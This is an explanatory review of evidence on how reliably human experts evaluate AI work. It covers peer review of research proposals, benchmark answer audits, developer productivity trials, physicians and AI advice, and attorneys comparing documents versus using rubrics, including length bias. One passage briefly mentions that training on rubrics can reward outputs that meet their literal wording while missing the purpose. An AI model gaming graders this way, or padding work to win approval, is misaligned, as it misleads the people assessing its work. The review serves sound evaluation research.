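The written reviews suggest that the shared error arose because people who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and said that it would be exciting if it did. In the first study, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). If reviewers all reward excitement, they will agree in overrating an exciting idea that fails. Reviewers who saw the experimental results noticed missing comparisons and high computing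 costs, which the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked.

One AI-generated proposal, for example, planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's output, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer called the lack of human ratings a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, scores for the AI ideas still fell much more than scores for the human ideas.

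The original scores also barely predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ideas. These figures are rough because the samples are small. For the AI ideas, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

This was a test of an especially hard kind of grading. A reviewer of a proposal has to predict the outcome of an experiment, while a lawyer who grades a memo has the finished memo and can check its citations. The later scores were also expert opinions, not direct measurements of scientific value, but those reviewers had the results and the code, which the earlier judges lacked, so their scores were a useful check.

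### Answers that experts had approved

Experts might do better on questions that have a definite answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions collected from subject experts to test AI models. Other experts reviewed the questions, and evaluators mark models against the approved answers.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used expert review and AI analysis, and concluded that 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

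The benchmark's organisers then checked questions in these fields themselves and put the figure at about 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count an answer as disputed. For factual questions, the higher figure may be more informative. If one reviewer finds a paper that contradicts the official answer and two others have not looked for one, a two-to-one vote for the answer is very weak evidence that it is right. But published papers can also be wrong, so a conflict with the literature does not prove that the answer is an error.

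This audit is directly relevant to grading because the original reviewers had to accept or reject each question along with its answer. It does not give their false positive rate, because calculating that also requires knowing how many wrong answers they rejected.

The reviewers were also checking a pool in which unusually many questions had wrong official answers. Contributors had to submit questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model will seem to get a question wrong whenever the official answer is mistaken. Suppose that contributors write 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models fail on all 50 of those and on 190 of the other 950, then 240 questions pass the filter, including the 50 bad ones. This raises the error rate from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the questions. A few minutes of expert attention might be adequate for the original 1,000 but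 quite inadequate for the 240.

Errors of this kind also distort models' scores. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score only about 82%, and a model that scores higher must be giving some of the same wrong answers.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The clearest case of experts agreeing on something false comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

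Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers a 38% reduction. The developers and both groups of experts all agreed that AI would save time.

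The developers were estimating how AI changed their speed, not grading work. They had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise, which nobody observes. A grader has the whole document available, so we can't assume that graders are off by a similar amount. But the trial does show that people with years of experience can share a mistaken belief about work they did themselves, even after finishing it.

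The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do unaided, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of the people who were keenest on AI.

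Developers may therefore have believed in a speed-up before it existed and kept believing in it as it became real. Their opinion was much the same before and after, so it would have been a poor guide to the change.

Survey answers can also agree with one another without being accurate. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, and median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Answers to the different questions were moderately consistent, but METR points out that this consistency is little help in testing whether people's perceptions match reality.

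METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, though they might have overcorrected or do different work from the other groups. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

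A newer design does not rely on anyone's impressions. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and measured each person's performance by the program's running time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

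### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Experts who work separately can still make the same error if they all read the same misleading suggestion. Trials of AI advice in medicine test this. The physicians in these trials are making diagnoses, not grading AI work, but the two tasks are similar in one respect, because the physicians must decide whether to accept the AI's suggestion.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, summarises several of these trials. In one, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation can make a wrong answer look better supported instead of exposing the bad reasoning behind it.

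Physicians also seem to disregard good advice. *AI Consilium* also summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians and AI together were not reliably better than the AI alone. Scepticism towards all AI advice would therefore be a poor remedy. Physicians need to recognise which suggestions are wrong, which they often can't do.

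*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study of physicians, reports both effects. When the AI is usually right, physicians who follow it more often will be more accurate on average but less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. Their average accuracy can therefore improve even as they exercise less independent judgment.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI assistance. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 of those 120 met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. A pathologist can adopt an error only when the AI makes one, so the harm rate is better measured against the 120 wrong predictions, where it is 10%, than against all assisted readings,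 where it is 0.2%.

A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how often the system will harm a diagnosis. The 10% is a better measure of how well pathologists detect the AI's errors, but even that is probably too favourable, because it seems to leave out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. A less accurate AI would give pathologists more errors to adopt, so the 0.2% would rise even if they were just as vigilant.

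Such advice can make a panel's majority wrong more often than right, as an invented example shows. Suppose three physicians would each diagnose a case correctly 80% of the time without help, so that a majority would be right about 90% of the time. If all three receive the same wrong suggestion, and each abandons a correct diagnosis half the time, then each is right 40% of the time and the majority only 35%. With nine physicians, the majority is right only 27% of the time, because adding experts makes a panel less accurate when each one is more likely to be wrong than right.

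Graders of AI work can be in this position even without an AI assistant. A confident memo is a kind of advice about what the law is, and every grader reads the same memo. One protection would be to have graders work out the main points from the source documents before they see the memo, but this takes much longer.

### When experts catch what tests miss

Expert judgment looks much better when compared with the automatic tests it is supposed to supplement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and a suite of tests checks whether each fix works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked whether the people who run these projects would accept the fixes.

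METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems without knowing who or what had written them. Most of the fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the tests. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted.

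The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, which is partly a matter of standards. They rejected others for the more serious reason that, in their judgment, the fix did not solve the problem or broke something else. If they were right, the tests had accepted software that does not work, and only an expert's reading revealed it. But the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks during the review, so some of the bugs they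 reported may not have been real.

A maintainer had once accepted every human fix, yet only 68% passed the second time. Carelessness seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They mostly recognised good work but differed over the final details, as one would expect if their standards vary. A project's rules may also have changed since it accepted the original fix.

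With only 47 human fixes, the 68% could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted could have an adjusted score from about 42% to 62%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with human and AI fixes, which blind review makes more plausible but does not guarantee. The exact size of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is therefore uncertain, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

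METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI explains in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail them. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid fixes for only one problem.

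These results concern models more than a year old, but experts still find shortcomings in models that do well on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch knows what it needs the work for, which is an advantage that a hired grader usually lacks.

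## Do experts judge better by comparing two pieces of work or by filling in a rubric?

GDPval's professionals compared whole deliverables, while *PRBench*'s experts marked answers one criterion at a time, but these projects can't show which method works better because their tasks and graders also differed. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by having practising attorneys use both methods on the same legal tasks. The attorneys' pairwise comparisons of AI-written documents matched the intended order of quality much better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. But the better documents were almost always longer, and a follow-up test suggests that about two thirds of the attorneys' preference for them was associated with length.

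### Making documents of known quality

To test a grading method, researchers need to know which documents are better before anyone grades them. Asking experts would favour one of the two methods from the start, because the experts would have to use either comparisons or rubrics. Yang and colleagues avoided this by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document to an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" standard on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity.

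The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection from the legal AI company Harvey, whose experts also wrote the rubrics. Sixteen tasks were transactional, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and fourteen concerned litigation. Each rubric had between 2 and 26 criteria.

The weakness of this design is that each document is labelled with the quality the model was told to produce, which may not be the quality it achieved. A model told to write an intermediate memo may still write one that a partner would find as useful as an excellent one. Yang and colleagues made two checks. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, preferred the excellent document to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good one to the intermediate one 67 times. Other ways of varying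 quality produced agreement of up to 90%, but Yang and colleagues wanted differences subtle enough to make the comparisons a real test. As a result, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the labels about three times in ten, and some of those labels may be wrong.

The 51 attorneys had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, an attorney received one document from each quality level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, alternating methods from one task to the next. They could not call a tie when comparing documents. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

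### What the attorneys' verdicts showed

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality document (equal rubric scores count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues calculated it for each task after pooling the verdicts of all the attorneys who used the same method. For rubrics, they averaged the scores at each quality level. For comparisons, they fitted a strength to each level with the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used for their reward model. With only three levels to order, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average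 of 0.908 is about what the attorneys would get by ordering the levels perfectly on 25 of the 30 tasks and swapping one neighbouring pair on each of the other five.

The win rate is more modest because it measures single judgments. Attorneys who compared two documents chose the one from the higher level about two-thirds of the time. The 95% confidence interval for comparison's lead over rubrics is 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

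Differences in how harshly attorneys mark can't explain much of the rubrics' poor performance in JudgmentBench, because each attorney scored all three levels of a task. A harsh marker would lower all three scores without changing their order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) did find a problem of this general kind among AI reviewers of research papers. The advantage of comparison there came from where the scores fell on the scale, and it disappeared once the researchers recalibrated them.

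### How 67% becomes 0.908

Pooling the attorneys' comparisons makes them much more accurate. On average, about 17 attorneys compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each attorney is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The actual average was close to this, at 91%. The pooled comparisons ranked good above intermediate on 93% of tasks, excellent above good on 83%, and excellent above intermediate on 97%. The pooled rubric scores did so on only 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks, which could easily have happened by chance.

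Russell Yang pointed out in a talk, which Snorkel AI published as *JudgmentBench* (2026), that enough judgments from annotators who are right only 51% of the time would push the correlation to 1. By the same majority calculation, it would take about 6,800 independent judgments of a pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The 0.908 therefore depends heavily on how many attorneys took part, and a law firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos should expect accuracy nearer 67%.

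Pooling removes only the errors that attorneys don't share. If a rubric leaves out what makes the excellent document better, the average scores will rank the documents only by the rubric's criteria, however many attorneys use it. Comparisons have the same problem. If most attorneys slightly prefer longer documents, pooling their comparisons will produce a nearly perfect ranking by length.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often attorneys agreed with one another. In 66.2% of comparisons, an attorney chose the same quality level as the majority of the others who had judged that task and pair of levels. Two attorneys picked at random agreed 55.3% of the time. Independent judges who were each right 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), so the attorneys seem to have had little in common beyond a general lean towards the higher level. These figures can't be compared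 with GDPval's 71%, though, because Claude wrote 50 versions of every document and two attorneys almost never saw the same pair of documents.

The most experienced attorneys matched the intended order least often. Those with up to seven years in practice matched it in about 74% of comparisons. Those with at least 20 years matched it in 55.7% of comparisons and, when they used rubrics, in 50.6% of pairs. Yang suggested in the talk that a weaker advantage for comparison among senior attorneys was probably an artefact of the rank correlation, which depends on sample size, but the win rates don't have that flaw and they fall too. Only seven attorneys had at least 20 years of experience, so the drop could be chance. It could also mean that senior attorneys look for something other than what the instructions to Claude varied, in which case the labels are doubtful, rather than the attorneys' judgment.

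### Why the rubrics separated so little

Total scores can vary widely without distinguishing better work from worse. The attorneys' rubric scores were spread across the whole available range, so the rubrics were not simply too easy. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the points that documents of different quality levels earned on each criterion. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent document earned more points in 14.1% of cases, the same number in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%.

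The rubrics had 13 criteria on average. An excellent document and an intermediate one would get different scores on only about three of them, and on each of those three the excellent document would score higher only about 57% of the time. The total score is therefore not much better than a guess at which document is excellent.

A criterion that checks whether something is present often produces a tie. Suppose a rubric gives a point for stating a filing deadline. An intermediate memo that only states the deadline earns the same point as an excellent memo that also explains what happens if the client misses it and notes that a pending motion might extend it. According to Yang's talk, the rubric for one task, finding the key facts in a deposition, awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. Yang and colleagues also examined five of the rubrics in detail and found that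 67 of the 84 items related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness.

The ties might also be correct. If both memos contain everything Harvey's experts considered necessary, a supervising lawyer might reasonably regard them as equally good, and the "excellent" label would mean only that one memo says more. The study doesn't rule this out, because its only evidence that the levels differ in quality is the instruction to Claude, one attorney's opinion and an AI judge's preferences.

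When an AI judge applies a rubric, deductions for errors can also flatten the differences between documents. GPT-5.4 gave better documents more positive points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average, from intermediate to excellent) but also deducted more for errors (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the net scores were nearly equal (7.5, 7.6 and 7.3). A longer document has more room for mistakes, and the rubrics subtract points for each one. Removing the deductions greatly improved GPT-5.4's ordering of the documents but made little difference to the attorneys'.

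### What happened when the worse document was longer

Claude wrote more when told to be excellent. The typical excellent document was about twice as long as the intermediate one and 1.4 times as long as the good one. Always choosing the longer document would have picked the higher-level one in 99.3% of the comparisons, compared with 66.9% for the attorneys and 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest win rate that Yang and colleagues reported for an AI judge making comparisons.

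The attorneys chose the shorter document about a third of the time, so they were not simply picking the longer one. But they worked fast. In a typical comparison, one document was about 600 words longer than the other. Reading those extra words at 250 words a minute would take more than two minutes, which is longer than the median comparison took. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so attorneys did not have to start afresh every time, but many of them must have skimmed. The study's instructions allowed them to skim the reference documents, some of which ran to more than 100 pages.

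To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one at the same quality setting, making it longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the rewrite would have about 2,000.

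| Pair | Judgments | Excellent preferred, original lengths | Excellent preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The attorneys went from preferring the excellent document to slightly preferring its rival. Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that does not (Q):

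original win rate = 50% + Q + L

reversed win rate = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Under the model, attorneys would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if the two were equally long. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 attorneys, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

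The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that the rewriting changed only length, which is hard to believe, because a language model told to double the length of a memo will probably add some analysis as well as padding. Suppose the additions made the weaker documents good enough to win over another 10% of the attorneys on merit. Then only 16.7 points of the 26.7-point fall would be due to length, L would be 8.3 points, and length's share would drop to 41%. If the padding instead made the documents worse by the same amount, the share would rise to about 90%.

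Even an accurate estimate of L would not measure bias, because legal work often gets longer by covering exceptions and competing readings, and an attorney who prefers the longer memo for that reason is judging well. To measure bias, researchers would need to add words that contribute nothing, or ask experts with plenty of time whether the rewritten documents had improved.

A bigger difference in length also did not seem to make attorneys much more likely to choose the longer document. They preferred the higher level in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. This is some evidence against the idea that length swayed them, although they may have favored the longer document regardless of how much longer it was.

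The reversal is still a serious problem for the headline result. Either length swayed the attorneys, or the rewritten documents had become as good as the "excellent" ones and the labels no longer described quality. In both cases, 0.908 overstates how well comparisons detect quality itself. The implied 57% at equal lengths is also only about three points above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved. But that rubric figure comes from all the pairs at their original lengths, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with lengths reversed, so we don't yet know how much of the gap between the methods would remain at equal lengths.

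### What comparison captures

The usual argument for comparison is that experts recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. A partner may see at once that a brief is persuasive but be unable to list in advance what would make it so. A simpler explanation is that choosing between two documents takes less mental effort than scoring one on its own. Yang and colleagues consider both plausible. They note that junior attorneys also did better with comparisons, which fits the second explanation better, since junior attorneys have less unspoken knowledge.

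*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), a report from an exam organisation, raises a third possibility, that comparison may get credit for the benefit of extra judges. Comparison schemes usually combine several judges, while ordinary marking relies on one. JudgmentBench is a fairer test in this respect, because similar numbers of attorneys used each method and comparisons still did better on single judgments.

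A study of law professors provides better evidence that comparisons can reflect a shared standard. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors made 2,918 blinded comparisons of short answers to contract law questions, mostly between an AI's answer and another professor's. The professors preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. When several of them judged the same pair, they agreed more often than their general preference for AI answers would explain. Agreement was highest on policy questions, at about 77%, even though it is hardest to write down what a right answer to those questions must contain.

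In that study too, length was the only writing feature significantly associated with winning. But the AI answers won more often than Salinas and colleagues predicted from length, structure, clarity and similar features. The professors therefore also liked something else about the answers, presumably including their legal content.

The evidence least favourable to comparison comes from a Norwegian university. In *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), nine law examiners compared 107 exam papers from two courses that already had grades from ordinary marking. The comparisons were highly consistent, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 for the two courses. After the course coordinators converted the rankings into grades, more than 90% of papers were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched it exactly.

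Papers that rose under comparison tended to be readable and clearly structured. One tax law paper rose from a C to an A. Two reviewers then read it closely, without knowing either grade, and gave it a strong D and a weak C. They found its structure very clear but its reasoning superficial, with the best parts at the beginning. A reviewer also rated the papers that had moved by a single grade, and found 17 of the 25 that fell hard to read and none fluent. That reviewer seems to have known which papers had fallen, which might have biased the ratings.

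Speed probably contributed. Four of the five climate law examiners took a median of about a minute and a half or less per comparison, for papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words, and some examiners admitted to reading only parts of them. The pace was similar in JudgmentBench, where attorneys above the median time matched the intended order in 70.8% of comparisons, against 64.9% for the faster ones.

AI judges seem to have a related weakness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding a distracting feature to one response changed AI judges' verdicts more often when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately. When two responses are equally good and the judge has to choose one, an irrelevant difference can easily determine the choice.

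Comparison is also not always faster. In JudgmentBench, three comparisons covered the same three documents as three rubric scores, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of documents. At the attorneys' median speeds, comparing every pair among six documents would take as long as scoring all six, and with ten documents it would take nearly twice as long (86 minutes against 47). Researchers can leave out most of the pairs, but a reliable ranking still needs many comparisons. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite an earlier study in which five science teachers spent 14 hours comparing 154 short answers that they could have marked in 3 hours.

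### What a rubric makes possible

A comparison leaves no record of why the judge preferred one document. Egelandsdal and Færstad's examiners worried about this, because students expect reasons for their grades. The exam board AQA warns in *Comparative Judgement* that students would find it hard to appeal against a mark when nobody can say what the judges based it on. With a rubric, a client or regulator can check a single criterion against the document.

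Developers can also use rubrics to find what to fix. If a model fails the criterion on termination dates in 60% of contract summaries, they know where it is weak, whereas losing 60% of comparisons shows only that it is behind.

The same features make rubrics attractive for training. A developer can score each output without comparing it to another, and can read the criteria the model is rewarded for meeting. Yang and colleagues cite studies in medicine and science in which models trained on rubric scores did better than models trained on a single overall rating. But training on a rubric can also reward outputs that meet its literal wording and miss its purpose. Yang and colleagues did not train any models themselves, so JudgmentBench does not show whether training on rubrics or on comparisons would produce better legal work.

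The best method probably depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers studies that used AI models as judges, recommends scoring each item separately when checking whether notes are complete or follow clinical guidelines, and comparing items when judging qualities such as clear communication. However, 85.7% of the studies it reviewed scored items separately whatever the task.

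JudgmentBench tested one set of rubrics, and others might have done better. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that expert-written rubrics in finance can contain confirmed errors, and each of its three analysts significantly preferred grading with its automatically generated rubrics. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar preference among five experts who ranked rubrics for judging long research answers. Rubrics built by pooling material from several AI-written reports won 70% of their comparisons, while human-written ones won 28%. But both results are about preference, and an expert may prefer a rubric because it looks thorough, even if it doesn't separate good work from bad.

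A better rubric may not be enough if the people using it are inexperienced. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) compared a holistic and an analytical marking scheme for undergraduate bioscience essays. Their title, *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, indicates that the markers' experience mattered more for reliability than the choice of scheme.

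### Using both

Experts can combine the two methods fairly easily. Salinas and colleagues let their professors flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning while comparing it with another. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, and the win rate alone would not have shown how often either kind was harmful. Examiners can also write a short reason for each choice, as Egelandsdal and Færstad's tax law examiners did. Those examiners took much longer than the climate law examiners, with medians from 2 to 22 minutes per comparison, but they also had longer papers to read.

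Yang and colleagues suggest letting experts consult a rubric while they compare, without adding up points. An expert would then have a reminder to check a contract's termination clause but could still give weight to something the rubric's author never thought of.

Comparisons can also improve the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method in which an AI model compares pairs of responses during training, writes new criteria based on the differences, and adds them to the human-written ones. Comparing the two summaries of the supply contract could show that only one mentions the second-year condition, and mentioning it could become a new criterion. But the comparison helps only if the judge notices that difference. A judge who checks neither summary against clause 14 might instead add a criterion for clear headings.

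## Are experts swayed by length, formatting and a confident tone?

Length can sway experts even when the extra words add nothing. In a randomised experiment, machine learning researchers gave padded peer reviews higher scores than the originals. Experts also tend to favour well-formatted AI work, but it is harder to say how much of this is bias, because formatting that makes a spreadsheet legible also makes it better. An often-cited result about confident tone comes from crowdworkers and may not hold for experts.

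### Why a preference for longer work is not yet a bias

The attorneys in JudgmentBench stopped preferring the "excellent" documents once the weaker ones were rewritten to be longer, but the rewriting may also have improved the weaker documents. Most studies of style have a similar problem.

Longer work is often better because its author had more to say. *On the peer review reports* (2023), for example, found that papers with longer peer reviews tend to collect more citations. An editor who just prefers long reviews may therefore choose well most of the time. If a study records only word counts and votes, its data can't show whether an editor chose this way or read every review closely.

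The clearest test is to change the presentation, keep the content the same and decide at random which version each expert sees. Researchers can also ask experts to score accuracy or safety separately, then check whether the preferred answer has the better scores. An easier method is to adjust statistically for length and formatting after experts have voted, but this can hide real differences in quality. If answers that mention a dangerous drug interaction are longer than answers that omit it, adjusting for length removes part of the credit the longer answers deserve.

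### Padding that adds nothing

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of the effect of length at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. The experimenters took ten human-written reviews of submitted papers and lengthened each one without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then gave each of 458 researchers a paper and one review of it, either the original or the padded version. All the researchers had reviewed papers or overseen reviews for the conference.

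The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, and the originals 3.73. If one researcher scored the padded version of a review and another scored the original, the padded version got the higher score 64% of the time, with ties split evenly.

The gap of 0.56 points is large compared with how much reviews differ in quality. Using a separate set of scores from the same conference, Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the underlying quality of reviews has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points (a variance of 0.58). Padding therefore raised scores by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average review to about the 77th percentile.

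The researchers made this error even when scoring separate criteria. Padding raised their scores for coverage the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. It also raised their scores for how well the reviewer understood the paper (by 0.25) and supported the claims (by 0.31). An expert who scores AI work with a rubric could make the same mistake on a criterion that requires a general impression, such as whether a memo covers the relevant issues. The mistake is less likely on a specific criterion, such as whether the memo states the 90-day notice period.

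The effect is probably not the same size for AI work as it was in this experiment. The padding nearly tripled the length, whereas the typical excellent document in JudgmentBench was about twice as long as the intermediate one. The researchers also knew they were in a study, and nothing depended on their scores. Each saw only one version, and repetition might be easier to notice with a shorter version alongside it. But the result shows that people with relevant expertise can mistake length for substance.

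### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI answers that clinicians prefer are also the ones they consider safe. Their data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate answers to medical questions and case descriptions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each one.

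The clinicians also scored answers on several criteria, from −2 to +2. A score of −1 or −2 meant that the answer had a clinically meaningful failure, such as misleading or dangerous content. Elhassan and colleagues checked votes against the same clinician's safety scores in the 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, that had all the necessary measurements.

The reported figures are how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored lower or the same. The difference between the two is the share of ties, and in the remaining cases the chosen answer scored higher.

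| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues gave two answers different scores for accuracy, they preferred the higher-scoring one about 97% of the time (61.0% of votes out of 63.1%). For harmlessness, they did so about 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the chosen answer scored no higher than the other in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion. But in nearly all of those votes, the two answers had the same score.

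A tie does not necessarily mean the clinician ignored safety. If both answers deserve +2 for harmlessness, the clinician can sensibly choose the clearer one. Ties between two unsafe answers are more worrying, because the vote still produces a winner without showing that both answers failed. Elhassan and colleagues do not report how many ties were of each kind. A five-point scale will also produce some ties between answers that differ slightly. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion the clinician had scored.

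The study has a different weakness that could make clinicians look like better judges than they are. The same person gave both the vote and the safety scores, so a clinician who is taken in by a polished answer may prefer it and also score it as more accurate. The data would then show preference and safety in agreement. The 2.1% covers only cases in which the clinician noticed that an answer was less accurate and chose it anyway. This concern is realistic because padding raised the scores for substance along with the overall score in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment. Detecting the problem would require a second group of clinicians, who had not voted on the answers, to check them against guidelines.

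### Did presentation matter more than safety?

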